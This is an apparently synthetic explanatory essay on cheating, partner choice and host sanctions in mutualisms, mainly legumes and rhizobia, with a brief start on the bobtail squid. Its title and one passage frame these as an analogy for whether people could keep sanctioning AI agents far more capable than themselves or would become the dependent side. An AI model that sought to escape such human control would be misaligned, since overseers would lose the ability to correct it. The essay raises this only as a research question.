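# Partner choice and host sanctions between unequal partners, from root nodules to AI agents

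## Cheating, partner choice and sanctions: the basic ideas

A mutualism is a relation between two species, or two kinds of agent, in which each gains from the other on balance. Peas, beans and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in small swellings on their roots, feed them sugars and receive nitrogen in return. Yucca plants need a moth to pollinate their flowers. The moth lays eggs inside the flowers, and her larvae eat some of the seeds. Biologists call the partner that houses or supplies the other the host, and the partner that lives in, on or from the host the symbiont. The two often differ greatly in size, speed or complexity. For example, a tree may live with ants, and a person lives with gut bacteria that divide within hours.

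In this field, biologists use words such as "choose", "cheat" and "punish" to describe effects on survival and reproduction, without implying intent. A plant punishes a bacterium if something the plant does leaves the bacterium with fewer descendants.

### Why giving is a puzzle

Mutual benefit does not explain mutualism by itself. *Biological trade and markets* (Hammerstein and Noë, 2016) illustrates this with the sale of a basket of cherries. Buyer and farmer both gain from the sale, yet the buyer will refuse it if another stall sells for less or if they can easily pick the cherries themselves. Because other organisms lack the contracts and courts available to human traders, a trade between them lasts only if each side does best by keeping to it.

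That condition is hard to meet because giving uses up resources, and it is even harder to meet when several symbionts share one host. Sharp and Foster (2022), in *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes*, quantify the problem. Suppose a new variant of a gut bacterium spends energy making a vitamin that its host needs. If every bacterium of that species in the host belongs to the same strain, they all spend the energy and all benefit from the host's better health. If ten strains live there in equal numbers and only one makes the vitamin, one cell in ten spends the energy, but the other nine benefit just as much. Those nine also have more energy left for dividing, so they tend to displace the one that makes the vitamin. A cheat, in this sense, is a partner that takes the benefits, gives less than others do, and reproduces more as a result.

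A human generation lasts about 30 years, which gives the bacteria inside one person a very long time to compete and makes cooperation harder to sustain. When Sharp and Foster raised the number of symbiont generations per host generation in their model, cooperation collapsed across a wide range of conditions. For cooperation to last, how well a symbiont reproduces has to depend on what it gives the host.

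### Four ways to make giving pay

Partner choice means picking better partners over worse ones, either before an exchange begins or by leaving one partner for another. For example, a cherry buyer who walks to the next stall is using partner choice.

A host sanction is a response that lowers the reproductive success of a symbiont that the host has already taken in but that gives too little. Similarly, a restaurant manager might give a slack waiter fewer shifts. The sanction is conditional if its severity depends on how the partner compares with the others available. For example, the waiter would keep all his shifts in a month when nobody better is looking for work.

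Hammerstein and Noë treat sanctions as one form of partner choice. *Hosts winnow symbionts with multiple layers of absolute and conditional discrimination mechanisms* (Montoya, Wendlandt and colleagues, 2023) instead separates the two by timing, so that choice comes before any exchange of resources and sanctions come after. Timing is the more useful criterion, because a host that chooses in advance needs some sign of quality, while a host that sanctions can wait for results. Montoya and colleagues found that one legume uses both, as successive filters.

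In partner-fidelity feedback, a symbiont that harms its host suffers because the host then does worse. The host does not need to respond to that symbiont in particular. This feedback can be enough to keep a mutualism stable. In *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, a plant and a root fungus reach a stable mutualism through one-to-one feedback without sanctions. As each partner grows, it acquires more and so has more to pass on. Stability is harder to explain when a host has ten strains, because a cheat then bears only part of the harm it does.

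Screening sets entry conditions that good partners can meet more easily than bad ones, so the host doesn't have to judge each candidate. For example, an employer who wants a fluent German speaker can write the whole job advertisement in German. *Let the Right One In* (Archetti, Úbeda and colleagues, 2011) brought the idea into biology from the economics of hiring, where applicants know their own quality better than the employer does. In the paper's simplest example, a candidate that stays away gets a payoff of 0.8. A candidate that enters gets 1, but meeting the condition reduces this by 0.1 for a good candidate and by 0.8 for a bad one. Entering leaves the good candidate with 0.9 and the bad one with 0.2, so only the good one enters.

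The host gets 1 from a good partner, 0.4 from a bad one and 0.8 alone. If half the candidates are good, letting everyone in brings the host 0.7 on average, less than it gets alone. The entry condition lowers the host's payoff by only 0.05, but the host has to set it before the candidates act. If both sides act at once in this example, the host ends up demanding nothing and every candidate enters.

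Screening selects for a partner's characteristics but does less to control its behaviour once it is inside the host, as Archetti and colleagues acknowledge. A symbiont that gets through can still live off its neighbours' efforts.

### Telling a sanction from automatic feedback

Sanctions and feedback are easy to confuse because both leave the cheat worse off. When a moth lays too many eggs in a yucca flower, the plant sheds the flower and the larvae die. The plant also sheds flowers that experimenters damage, which suggests that it is limiting its losses on any damaged flower rather than sanctioning the moth. Shou (2015), in *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms*, describes the test that grew out of this dispute, in which a response specific to cheating counts as partner choice (in the broad sense that includes sanctions) and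 a response to any damage counts as feedback. Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2010), in *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism*, had already argued that the published data on yuccas and legumes, the two textbook cases of sanctions, fit feedback better.

Shou argues that the test could miss a real sanction. If a plant evolved a way to recognize cheats, it would probably respond through the shedding mechanism it already had, so flowers would drop after both cheating and ordinary damage. Shou proposes specifying the level being examined. The whole yucca keeps some broods of larvae and discards others, which is choice. At the level of a single flower, the flower and the larvae inside it live or die together, which is feedback.

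Comparing symbionts on the same host can show which partner controls the other. If a cheat suffers only because its host grows badly, the honest symbionts on that host should suffer too, whereas a sanction harms the cheat and spares its neighbours. In 2003, Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues looked for this pattern in soybeans, down to the single nodule, in *Host sanctions and the legume-rhizobium mutualism*.

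An automatic shut-off inside each nodule or flower could still explain that result. A further test is to hold a symbiont's output constant and change its neighbours. A conditional sanction should become harsher when a better partner is present, while a simple reaction to damage should stay the same. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) report such conditional sanctions in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*. Competition between nodules for the plant's sugar might produce them without any dedicated machinery for detecting cheats, but the poor partner would still be worse off.

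### When punishment deters

A small calculation shows what a sanction needs in order to work. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a symbiont gains *c* by cheating, that the host catches a cheat with probability *d* and wrongly punishes a cooperator with probability *f*, and that punishment costs the symbiont *s*. On average a cheat then nets *c* − *ds*, and a cooperator nets −*fs*. Cheating fails to pay when

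(*d* − *f*)*s* > *c*.

Suppose a partner gains *c* = 10 by cheating and loses *s* = 50 when sanctioned, and the host wrongly sanctions cooperators at a rate of *f* = 0.1. If the host catches 60% of cheats, cheating adds an expected loss of (0.6 − 0.1) × 50 = 25, which exceeds the gain of 10, so sanctions deter it. If the host catches 25%, the added loss is (0.25 − 0.1) × 50 = 7.5, so cheating leaves the partner better off. The break-even detection rate is *d* = 0.3.

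Deterrence depends on the difference between *d* and *f*, so a host that punishes cheats and cooperators equally often deters nobody, however severe the punishment. If *d* stays at 0.25, the host could restore deterrence by raising *s* above roughly 67, but the average cooperator would then lose about 6.7 to mistaken punishment, up from 5. That loss may drive good partners away. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, a study of people, notes that an otherwise good cooperator punished for an honest mistake may leave for a more forgiving partner, particularly where switching is easy.

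The chance of detection can also change as the symbionts evolve. When Sharp and Foster let the hosts in their model favour more cooperative symbionts, cooperation recovered. Many symbiont generations per host generation now helped, because the host's selection had longer to act. These results depended on a fixed link between the trait the host monitored and the help the symbiont gave. Once the symbionts could evolve the two separately, they kept the trait and cut the help, so *d* fell to *f* in the inequality, and control and cooperation both collapsed.

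Host control can also disappear because it works. When no new variants arrived from outside, every symbiont in the model became cooperative. The hosts then gained nothing from spending resources on control, so they lost it, and cooperation disappeared afterwards. Sharp and Foster doubt that this happens much in nature, where mutation and immigration keep supplying worse partners.

### Why punishing can pay the host

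So far we have assumed that hosts punish, without explaining why. If sanctions improve the next generation of symbionts, every host in the neighbourhood benefits, including those that never punished. Hammerstein and Noë make this point about the first yuccas to shed overloaded flowers, which would have gained nothing from any effect this had on moth evolution. They think it more likely that the plants already had a general mechanism for cutting off damaged flowers and fruit, and that this mechanism punished moths as a by-product.

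A more direct reason comes from a 2002 model of legumes and rhizobia by West, Kiers and colleagues, in *Sanctions and mutualism stability*. In the model, natural selection favours plants that send more resources to the nodules that fix more nitrogen, or that are less likely to let those nodules die. The plant benefits right away, whatever happens to the bacteria later, because resources withheld from a poor partner go to a better one. Suppose a plant has 10 units of sugar to divide between two nodules, and one returns 3 units of nitrogen per unit of sugar while the other returns 1. An even split brings in 20 units of nitrogen, while giving 8 units of sugar to the better nodule and 2 to the worse brings in 26.

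The consequences are larger for the bacteria. West and colleagues had argued that rhizobia would probably not evolve to fix much nitrogen unless plants imposed sanctions. The model added a reason for the plants to impose them.

The same arithmetic suggests an answer to the question in their paper's subtitle, which is when hosts should tolerate less beneficial partners. If the better nodule is replaced with one that returns nothing, the nodule that returns 1 becomes the best use of the plant's sugar, and starving it would only hurt the plant. A host therefore benefits from keeping a mediocre partner while nothing better is available and giving it less when a better one appears. This also narrows the disagreement with Weyl and colleagues, who think sanctions are unlikely to evolve from scratch. Their argument concerns punishment that leaves the host worse off, whereas a plant benefits from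 moving sugar to a better nodule.

Akçay and Simms (2011), in *Negotiation, sanctions and context dependency in the legume-rhizobium mutualism*, are less optimistic about how far the plant can enforce cooperation. They treat the exchange between the plant and its nodules as a biochemical negotiation. In their model, the plant can reward a better strain only if that strain also strengthens the plant's negotiating position with its other nodules, and even effective sanctions do not by themselves keep cooperative strains in the population.

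### Capability, control of reproduction and outside options

A claim that one partner "holds the power" can refer to its capability, its control of the other's reproduction, or its outside option. Capability is what a partner can do, such as sense, move, produce or solve problems. Control of reproduction means determining which variants of the other partner multiply, how much and when. An outside option is what a partner would get if it left, by living alone or joining another partner.

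Capability and control of reproduction often belong to different partners. A yucca moth can fly and find flowers, which a yucca cannot do, but the yucca determines which moth larvae survive by shedding some of its flowers. Plant breeders similarly control the reproduction of wheat, and AI companies now control the copying of their models.

A weaker partner can also be useful to a more capable one. Hammerstein and Noë recall the economist David Ricardo's example, in which Portugal produces both wine and cloth more efficiently than England. The two countries still gain by trading if England gives up less wine than Portugal does for each extra unit of cloth. Ricardo's argument establishes only that there are gains to share. How the partners divide them depends heavily on their outside options.

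Archetti and colleagues' model illustrates the effect. Suppose a symbiont's effort *e* brings the host 2*e* and reduces the symbiont's payoff by *e*², and let *A* be the symbiont's payoff from living free. The host must give the symbiont at least *A* + *e*² to retain it, so the host does best at *e* = 1, whatever the value of *A*. If *A* rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the amount the host must give rises from 1.2 to 1.8 and the amount it keeps falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while the symbiont's effort stays the same.

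Hammerstein and Noë describe an experiment with wild vervet monkeys that separates the effect of outside options from that of rank. The experimenters enabled a low-ranking female to provide food for her group, and the others groomed her in return. They groomed her most while she was the only provider, and significantly less when a second female could also provide food, because the group then had an alternative.

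Outside options also limit punishment. A partner that is free to leave can lose no more from punishment than it would lose by leaving. If it would lose 5 by leaving, *s* cannot exceed 5, and a partner that gains 10 by cheating will keep cheating even if the host catches it every time. *A biological employment model of reproductive inequality* applies the same logic within a species. In that model, a dominant male has power over a subordinate because he grants conditional access to a resource that the subordinate would do worse without.

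Evolution can remove outside options altogether. Bullhorn acacias feed their resident ants a nectar with almost no sucrose, the sugar that attracts most other ants, and the residents have lost the ability to digest sucrose. The trees have also come to rely on the ants for protection, because their leaves lack the defensive alkaloids of other acacias. Neither partner can easily do without the other, so neither has much to gain from cheating.

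Partners need not depend on each other equally. When one partner is far larger, cleverer or more powerful than the other, what decides which one sets the terms and which one can no longer leave? Could people sanction a population of AI agents much more capable than themselves, or would people become the dependent side?

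## Legumes and nitrogen-fixing bacteria

A pea plant may carry nearly two hundred root nodules, and several competing strains of bacteria may live in them. Each seedling picks up these bacteria from the soil rather than inheriting them through the seed, which biologists call horizontal transmission. Most of the bacteria's descendants will live on other plants.

### How the exchange works

Nitrogen gas makes up most of the air, but plants cannot use it until something converts it to ammonia, a process called fixation. Legumes and their bacterial partners, rhizobia, carry out roughly half of the nitrogen fixation on land, according to *Host-imposed control mechanisms in legume–rhizobia symbiosis* (Porter, Dupin and colleagues, 2024).

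The root releases flavonoids, compounds that attract rhizobia. Compatible rhizobia respond with signalling molecules called Nod factors. When receptors on the root detect these, a root hair curls around a few bacterial cells and traps them. A narrow tube, the infection thread, then grows inward from the root hair. The bacteria multiply along it while the root tissue swells into a nodule. Plant cells in the nodule take the bacteria in and wrap them in membrane, and the bacteria turn into bacteroids, the form that fixes nitrogen. One infected plant cell can hold thousands of these membrane packets.

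The plant sends sucrose to the nodule, where plant cells break it down into simpler carbon compounds, mainly malate and succinate. The bacteroids use these as fuel and return ammonia. Fixation takes a lot of energy, using 16 molecules of ATP (the molecule that cells use to carry energy) for each molecule of nitrogen gas. The bacteroids need oxygen to respire, but oxygen damages nitrogenase, the enzyme that fixes nitrogen. A layer of tightly packed cells around the nodule therefore lets in only a little oxygen, and the plant can adjust how much. Inside, a protein called leghaemoglobin carries the oxygen to the bacteroids and gives a working nodule its pink colour.

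When the nodule ages and breaks down, bacteria escape into the soil, usually in far greater numbers than entered. Soybean bacteroids can then reproduce again, but in peas, peptides from the plant turn the bacteroids into swollen cells that cannot reproduce. Only the undifferentiated bacteria in a pea nodule, which never fixed nitrogen, reach the soil. A pea bacteroid can therefore contribute to the next generation only by helping its relatives in the nodule.

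Rhizobia can't use the carbon that fuels nitrogen fixation for their own growth and reserves. Many store carbon in a polymer called PHB, which helps them survive in the soil between hosts. When researchers disabled PHB production in a strain that lives on beans, the strain supplied its host with more nitrogen. A bacterium could presumably cheat by storing more PHB and fixing less nitrogen.

### Why bacteria fix nitrogen at all

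In the earlier of their two 2002 papers on sanctions, West and colleagues modelled two explanations for nitrogen fixation that don't involve sanctions. Fixing nitrogen might make the plant leak more nutrients to the bacterium's relatives in the nearby soil, or it might help the whole plant grow, giving it more carbon for every nodule. In the models, neither effect favoured much fixation, but sanctions did.

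The effect of sanctions also depends on how closely related the bacteria within a nodule are. A simplified version of the argument, with invented functions, shows why. Suppose a bacterium spends a fraction *x* of its carbon on fixation and the rest on reproduction. The nodule's carbon supply is proportional to *y*ᵏ, where *y* is the average fixation by the bacteria in the nodule and *k* is how strongly the plant responds to differences between nodules. Let *r* be the relatedness within the nodule, which is 1 if they all belong to one clone and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A small increase in *x* reduces the bacterium's own reproduction in proportion to 1/(1 − *x*), and raises the supply to the bacterium and its relatives in proportion to *rk*/*x*. The two balance at

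*x* = *rk*/(1 + *rk*).

With *k* = 1 and a single clone in the nodule, a bacterium does best by spending half the carbon on fixation. If relatedness, *r*, drops to 0.2, the best share falls to a sixth. If the plant treats all its nodules alike, a bacterium benefits from fixation only through the growth of the whole plant. With 100 nodules, each founded by a different strain, relatedness across the plant is then 0.01 and the best share is about 1%.

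Sanctions on nodules work best when each nodule holds a single strain, because the plant can then respond only to how much nitrogen a nodule supplies, without having to tell bacteria apart.

### Forcing soybean bacteria to cheat

Good and poor strains usually differ in many ways besides fixation, which makes them hard to compare. In their 2003 soybean experiments, Kiers and colleagues therefore used one good strain and replaced the nitrogen in the air with argon, an inert gas, while keeping oxygen at its normal level of about 20%. This left the bacteria with almost no nitrogen to fix, and the researchers estimated that fixation fell to about 1% of normal.

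They tested this at three scales. They grew 11 pairs of whole plants for three months, with one plant of each pair in air and the other in the argon mixture. They also divided the roots of 12 plants between two chambers, one with each gas, and harvested the plants after five weeks. Finally, they enclosed two nodules of equal size on the same plant in separate small chambers and supplied one with air and the other with the argon mixture for ten days. They repeated this experiment six times.

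At all three scales, more bacteria grew in the nodules that could fix nitrogen, and preventing the bacteria from fixing it cut their reproductive success by about half. In the experiments on whole plants and half root systems, the fixing nodules also released about twice as many bacteria into the surrounding sand or water. Those bacteria survived better over five months in sand.

Partner-fidelity feedback could explain the result for whole plants, but not the other two results, because in those comparisons fixing and non-fixing nodules shared a plant. A nitrogen shortage in the bacteria kept in argon also seems an unlikely explanation, since Kiers and colleagues calculated that even 1% of normal fixation would have supplied enough nitrogen for the bacteroids to quadruple in ten days.

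They proposed that the plant punishes a nodule by restricting its oxygen. Within 48 hours, the layer around the non-fixing nodules had become less permeable and the oxygen inside had fallen. If the plant had cut off carbon first, the bacteria would have respired less and oxygen would have built up. The change was also probably not a general reaction to nitrogen shortage, because a shortage of nitrogen in the soil makes the layer more permeable.

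The oxygen explanation has since become less certain. Porter and colleagues, who include Kiers and another of the original experimenters, write that it is unclear whether reduced oxygen directly causes the bacteria to reproduce less. They also point out that argon mimics a cheat imperfectly, because nitrogenase still uses energy when there is no nitrogen, producing hydrogen gas. A real cheat would save that energy. One soybean experiment with a non-fixing mutant found no loss of bacterial fitness in nodules up to five weeks old, although a loss might have appeared later.

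A strain that fixes no nitrogen is an extreme case. In *Measured sanctions*, Kiers, Rousseau and Denison (2006) varied the nitrogen in the gas so that soybean bacteria fixed at about 1, 17, 33, 50 or 100% of their potential. The bacteria's fitness rose with the amount they fixed, which suggests that sanctions are graded and that a strain that fixes half its potential also does worse.

When the researchers added nitrate, a form of nitrogen that roots can absorb directly, the sanctions became more severe. One plausible reason is that a plant with another source of nitrogen loses less by starving a mediocre nodule.

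### Whether peas choose before infection

A plant would use fewer resources by keeping poor strains out than by building nodules for them and then withdrawing support. In *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, Westhoek, Field and colleagues (2017) tested whether peas can keep such strains out. They disabled *nifH*, a gene that bacteria need for fixation, to make a non-fixing strain that was otherwise identical to its parent. Marker genes let them stain the nodules magenta or blue according to the strain inside. They then gave peas the fixing and non-fixing strains in ratios of 1:10, 1:1 and 10:1.

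The plants showed no sign of favouring the fixing strain at entry. The percentage of nodules it occupied rose with its percentage of the mixture at a slope of 0.99, where 1 means no choice. The plants did treat the nodules differently once they had formed. After three weeks, fixing nodules covered 1.20 square millimetres on average, and non-fixing nodules covered less than half that.

Timing explains part of this result. Bacteria begin fixing nitrogen only after they have entered the root and the nodule has developed, so the plant cannot assess their performance at entry. Westhoek and colleagues add that bacteria evolve much faster than plants, and that a mutation in any of many genes can make a strain fix less nitrogen. To exclude each new kind of poor strain in advance, the plant would need a new way of recognizing it. A sanction based on the nitrogen delivered works against all of these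 strains, including ones the plant's ancestors never encountered.

Other legumes do show partner choice, but they appear to base it on molecular signals. For example, soybeans with a common gene variant called *Rj4* refuse many strains that would turn their leaves yellow, because they detect proteins that these strains secrete. *Compatibility between Legumes and Rhizobia* reports that common beans from Mesoamerica select strains carrying a particular version of a Nod-factor gene, while those from the Andes do not.

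These signals help only as long as the strains that send them also fix nitrogen well. Porter and colleagues find little evidence of such a link in the bacterial genome. The genes that affect quality lie in regions that bacteria often gain, lose and recombine, which would quickly break the link. A strain can keep the accepted signal but stop fixing nitrogen, and legumes typically fail to exclude such mutants. The filters that Montoya and colleagues found suggest that partner choice may still remove many poor strains before sanctions act on the rest.

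### Judging nodules against one another

Intermediate strains, which fix some nitrogen but not much, are common in the field, while strains that fix none are rare. An intermediate strain can be worth keeping, so a plant would often do badly if it held strains to a fixed standard. Westhoek, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional sanctioning in a legume-Rhizobium mutualism*, modelled how a plant should treat an intermediate strain and then tested the predictions on peas.

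The peas tolerated the intermediate strain only when no better strain was available. Its nodules were large and healthy when the plant's other nodules held a non-fixing strain, but small and white when the plant also had a highly effective strain. In the second case, the plant reduced the nodules' carbon supply before they were visibly smaller, and they later contained fewer living bacteria. The strain was the same in both cases, so its own quality could not explain the difference.

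Sanctions in pea nodules develop over several weeks, according to a timeline that Underwood and colleagues assembled from their own work and earlier experiments. Sanctioned nodules are smaller by day 16 after infection. By day 28 they contain fewer bacteroids, and the undifferentiated bacteria are smaller, a sign of starvation, though their number has not fallen. The plant cells visibly deteriorate by day 35, and the number of undifferentiated bacteria has collapsed by day 56. In peas, only these bacteria leave descendants, so an experiment that stops at four weeks can miss the evolutionarily important drop in their numbers.

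Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, examined how plants compare their nodules. They divided each plant's roots between two pots, then either put a good strain in one pot and a mediocre strain in the other or mixed both strains in both pots. The mediocre strain's nodules were equally small in both arrangements. A mediocre strain therefore gains nothing by clustering, and the plant must compare nodules across its whole root system.

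They also used a third strain to test how small a difference the plant responds to. It fixed nitrogen at about 67% of the best strain's rate, compared with about 43% for the mediocre strain. The 67% strain formed smaller nodules when it shared a plant with the best strain than when it was alone. When it shared a plant with the 43% strain, only the 43% strain's nodules shrank. A strain with a smaller shortfall than these might still escape sanctions.

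The size difference between fixing and non-fixing nodules is greater when a pea plant has both strains to choose between. *Managing Friends and Foes*, a study of more than 13,000 pea nodules, found that fixing nodules were 21% larger than non-fixing ones when each plant had only one of the strains. When plants had both, fixing nodules were 35% larger than in single-strain plants and non-fixing ones were 20% smaller, so the fixing nodules were about twice the size of the non-fixing ones. Both wild and domesticated peas responded this way.

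A market is a useful comparison, except that the plant cannot quickly replace a poor nodule with a good one. It can "choose" only among the partners it has already taken in, and it has to support mediocre ones if it has none better.

### Why poor strains survive

Experiments over several rounds of growth show that plants can shift a bacterial population towards better strains. In *Spatio-temporal control of mutualism in legumes helps spread symbiotic nitrogen fixation*, Daubech, Remigi and colleagues (2017) found that nitrogen-fixing bacteria became more common over repeated cycles on mimosa plants, and spread faster when each cycle lasted longer. Batstone and colleagues ran an evolution experiment with barrel medick, a relative of alfalfa. According to The Molecular Ecologist's *Hosts select symbionts for greater mutual benefit, an evolutionary experiment shows* (2020), the more beneficial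 starting strain increased rapidly on all five plant lines, including the less choosy ones.

Yet poor strains remain common in nature. One explanation is that they sometimes share a nodule with a good strain. If the plant can respond only to the nodule's total output, the poor strain benefits from the nitrogen the good strain fixes.

Estimates of how often nodules are mixed, meaning they contain more than one strain, vary widely. Westhoek and colleagues found two strains in about 2% of their pea nodules in 2017. In *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* (2007), Denison, Ratcliff and colleagues reported that mixed nodules were common in wild-growing lupines. Porter and colleagues cite rates around 20% in both field and laboratory studies. In the 2017 pea experiments, a tenfold increase in bacterial density raised the share of mixed nodules by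 almost two percentage points.

Mixed nodules can give a rare cheat considerable protection from sanctions even when their average frequency is low. In the 2017 study, the frequency of mixed nodules fitted the formula *pqε*, where *p* and *q* are the shares of fixing and non-fixing bacteria and *ε* is the chance that two bacteria enter together. If the three mixtures counted equally, the 2% average implies that *ε* is about 0.15. When non-fixing bacteria are very rare, almost any bacterium that enters with one is a fixer, so about 15% of the nodules they occupy would also contain a fixer.

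How much protection this gives depends on the host. Underwood and colleagues examined pea nodules that held both a fixing and a non-fixing strain, and found no sign that the plant treated the two differently. The strains had similar numbers of bacteroids, and the cells of both burst when the nodule deteriorated. The plant did sanction the mixed nodule as a whole, but less severely than a nodule with only non-fixers, so the fixing strain was penalised along with the cheat. At 28 days, however, the non-fixing strain had more undifferentiated bacteria than the fixing one, which is the kind of advantage a cheat would need.

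In some other legumes, including *Lotus* and mimosa, plant cells that contain the poor strain die earlier than their neighbours in the same nodule. The difference from peas may be due to how the bacteria reproduce. Bacteroids in those plants can still reproduce, so killing the cells around them directly reduces the poor strain's descendants. In peas it would kill only bacteroids that would never reproduce. The evidence for peas conflicts, though, as *Managing Friends and Foes* reports sanctions within mixed pea nodules, which weakened when aphids attacked the plant.

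Being common also protects a poor strain. Underwood and Poole gave peas a good and a mediocre strain in ratios from 1:9 to 9:1. The more nodules the mediocre strain occupied, the larger its nodules grew, while the size of the good strain's nodules did not depend on their number. A plant with few good nodules cannot get enough nitrogen from them alone, so it has to feed the others. The mediocre nodules approached the size of the good ones but never reached it. Selection against a poor strain is therefore weak when it dominates, but dominance alone gives it no advantage over the good strain.

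A strain that fixes little nitrogen may still have an advantage in forming nodules, because success in the soil and at the root surface depends on swimming, attachment and antibiotics, none of which need be related to fixing nitrogen. *Competition, Nodule Occupancy, and Persistence of Inoculant Strains* notes that poor fixers often outcompete good ones in this way. Farmers encounter the problem when they add an effective strain to a field and the local bacteria take most of the nodules. The added strain may then be too scarce for the plant's sanctions to help it much.

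Some bacteria also interfere with the plant's control. Denison and colleagues found that rhizobia that disrupt signalling by the plant hormone ethylene accumulated more resources in their nodules. Certain rhizobial strains on soybean form many nodules but fix little nitrogen, and the plant seems to have no control over them. Other rhizobia carry a gene, *hrrP*, whose product breaks down peptides that the plant uses against bacteria. In *Negotiating mutualism*, Wendlandt, Roberts and colleagues (2022) found that the effect of *hrrP* varied with the host's genes and from year to year, and they warned against extrapolating from laboratory studies of a single variant.

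### Sanctions, feedback or negotiation

Weyl and colleagues object to the sanctions account because they think the published legume data fit partner-fidelity feedback better. Most of these results are compatible with their objection. Plants generally put more growth into parts that bring in resources than into parts that do not, as when they grow more roots in a rich patch of soil. If they treat nodules the same way, these results can be explained without a response that evolved to punish cheats.

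Underwood and Poole consider a version of this idea in which carbon simply flows to wherever bacteria use it fastest, which would favor nodules that fix a lot of nitrogen because they also burn a lot of carbon. They reply that this would also reward a strain that used carbon for its own reproduction and fixed nothing. The argon experiments count against it too. Nitrogenase keeps using energy in argon, so nodules in argon should still draw a lot of carbon, yet they did worse.

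This reply does not cover feedback that responds to a nodule's nitrogen output. Underwood and Poole propose a mechanism of this kind, in which the plant compares each nodule's output with its own overall nitrogen status, and this could be part of ordinary growth control. Nobody has identified the signal that carries this information. Underwood and Poole suggest looking for pea mutants that have lost the ability to sanction, which would also show whether a plant can lose it without disturbing the rest of its growth.

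The plant may do more than withhold food. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* compared working nodules with nodules containing a non-fixing mutant and nodules kept in argon. The plant made less leghaemoglobin and other symbiotic proteins in both kinds of failing nodule, and several markers of its disease defences were active. A targeted attack would explain these changes, but so might the ordinary breakdown of a dying nodule.

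What the plant's response is called matters little for the bacteria's evolution, because a strain that supplies less nitrogen than its neighbours on the same plant leaves fewer descendants, whatever the response originally evolved for. The dispute matters more for how secure the arrangement is. Hosts could lose a specialized response once cheats became rare, as in Sharp and Foster's model, but a plant would keep a response that also governed the growth of its roots.

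Akçay and Simms question whether the plant controls the relationship. In their negotiation model, a plant can do worse with two strains available than with either strain alone, because each nodule's share depends on what the plant could get from the others. Partner-fidelity feedback could maintain cooperative strains where sanctions alone could not, provided that the more cooperative strains also gave the plant better alternatives in its exchanges with other nodules. No experiment described here has tested that condition.

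Another criticism is that there may be few real cheats to punish. A strain that is bad at fixing nitrogen is a cheat only if it reproduces more as a result. Friesen (2012), in *Widespread fitness alignment in the legume–rhizobium symbiosis*, pooled published experiments and found that the strains that helped plants most also tended to do best themselves. Frederickson (2013), in *Rethinking mutualism stability*, argued that there was little evidence of cheats in mutualisms generally. Daubech and colleagues write that the non-fixing strain in their mimosa experiments was not a cheat in this sense, because it multiplied no better than the fixing one.

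The main reply is that sanctions would produce this pattern. If plants starve nodules that fix little nitrogen, the strains in them will do badly, so we can't infer from their failure how they would do on a host that never punished. Cases where bacteria escape sanctions would be more informative. The surplus of non-fixing bacteria in mixed pea nodules fits the idea that fixing nitrogen puts bacteria at a disadvantage, and Underwood and Poole cite a 2025 study by Brar and colleagues in which non-fixing bacteria escaped sanctions in alfalfa and grew as parasites. Researchers still need to count how many descendants these bacteria leave in the soil and on the next plant. Until then, the evidence that poor strains exist is much stronger than the evidence that they benefit from fixing less nitrogen.

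### When plants no longer need the bacteria

Fertilizer gives a legume nitrogen without the need to feed bacteria. In the soybean experiments of 2006, added nitrate made sanctions harsher, but a larger supply seems to have the opposite effect. Fronk and colleagues (2025), in *Nitrogen fertilization nullifies host sanctions against non-fixing rhizobia*, grew 280 *Lotus* plants with a fixing strain, a non-fixing mutant, both or neither. The plants received either no nitrogen or one of four nitrogen compounds, in amounts that earlier work had shown to be best for growth without rhizobia.

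Unfertilized plants rewarded the fixing strain and sanctioned the mutant, but fertilized plants did not discriminate between them. Fertilized plants formed miniature nodules with few bacteria of either kind, and avoided most of the harm from cheats by withdrawing from the exchange. *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* (Oono, Muller and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result in beans, where nitrate eliminated differences between better and worse strains.

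The amount of nitrogen may explain why these results differ from those of the soybean experiment. A modest supply lets the plant be more selective while still benefiting from its best nodules. With a full supply, the plant needs no nodules, so the difference between a good and a bad one no longer affects its growth. This is an interpretation, since the experiments also used different plants and methods. By the deterrence inequality, a plant that treats both strains alike does not deter cheating.

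The individual plant loses little by this, but over many generations the bacteria may change. *Long-term nitrogen addition causes the evolution of less-cooperative mutualists* (Weese et al., 2015) compared rhizobia from plots that had received nitrogen fertilizer for 22 years with rhizobia from unfertilized plots nearby. Clover grown with bacteria from the fertilized plots produced 17 to 30% less biomass than clover grown with bacteria from the unfertilized plots. All the clover grew under the same conditions, so the difference came from the bacteria. A later plant that needed nitrogen would find worse partners in the fertilized plots.

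Breeding may also weaken a legume's ability to sanction ineffective rhizobia. Breeders often select crops in fertile soil, where a plant that sanctions poorly can still yield well. Kiers, Hutton and Denison (2007), in *Human selection and the relaxation of legume defences against ineffective rhizobia*, compared six soybean cultivars that represented about 60 years of breeding. When given a mixture of effective and ineffective strains, the older cultivars came closer than the newer ones to the seed yield they achieved with the effective strain alone.

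This decline may not be general. In *Managing Friends and Foes*, domesticated peas with two strains still favoured their fixing nodules, as wild peas did. Six cultivars are also too few to show what caused the difference in soybeans. Breeders may have relaxed selection on sanctions, or lost useful genes by chance when they bred from few plants. Porter and colleagues mention both possibilities and suggest that breeders could select for stronger host control. They would have to do so in soil where the plants depend on their bacteria for nitrogen, because the difference between discriminating and indiscriminate plants hardly shows in a well-fertilized field.

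## The bobtail squid and its luminous bacteria

The Hawaiian bobtail squid, *Euprymna scolopes*, hatches without its symbiont, the marine bacterium *Vibrio fischeri*, and takes it up from the surrounding water, much as a pea seedling takes up rhizobia from the soil. The bacterium glows when its cells are crowded. The squid houses it in an internal light organ where normally no other species lives. Because only one kind of bacterium is involved, researchers can follow the relationship from first contact and change the bacterium one gene at a time.

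### What each side gets

The squid buries itself in sand by day and feeds in shallow water at night. A predator below could see the squid's dark outline against the moonlit surface. The light organ shines downwards and hides the outline, and the bacteria get food and shelter in return. There is little direct evidence for this camouflage. *Divining the Essence of Symbiosis* describes it as a hypothesis without good proof for marine animals in general.

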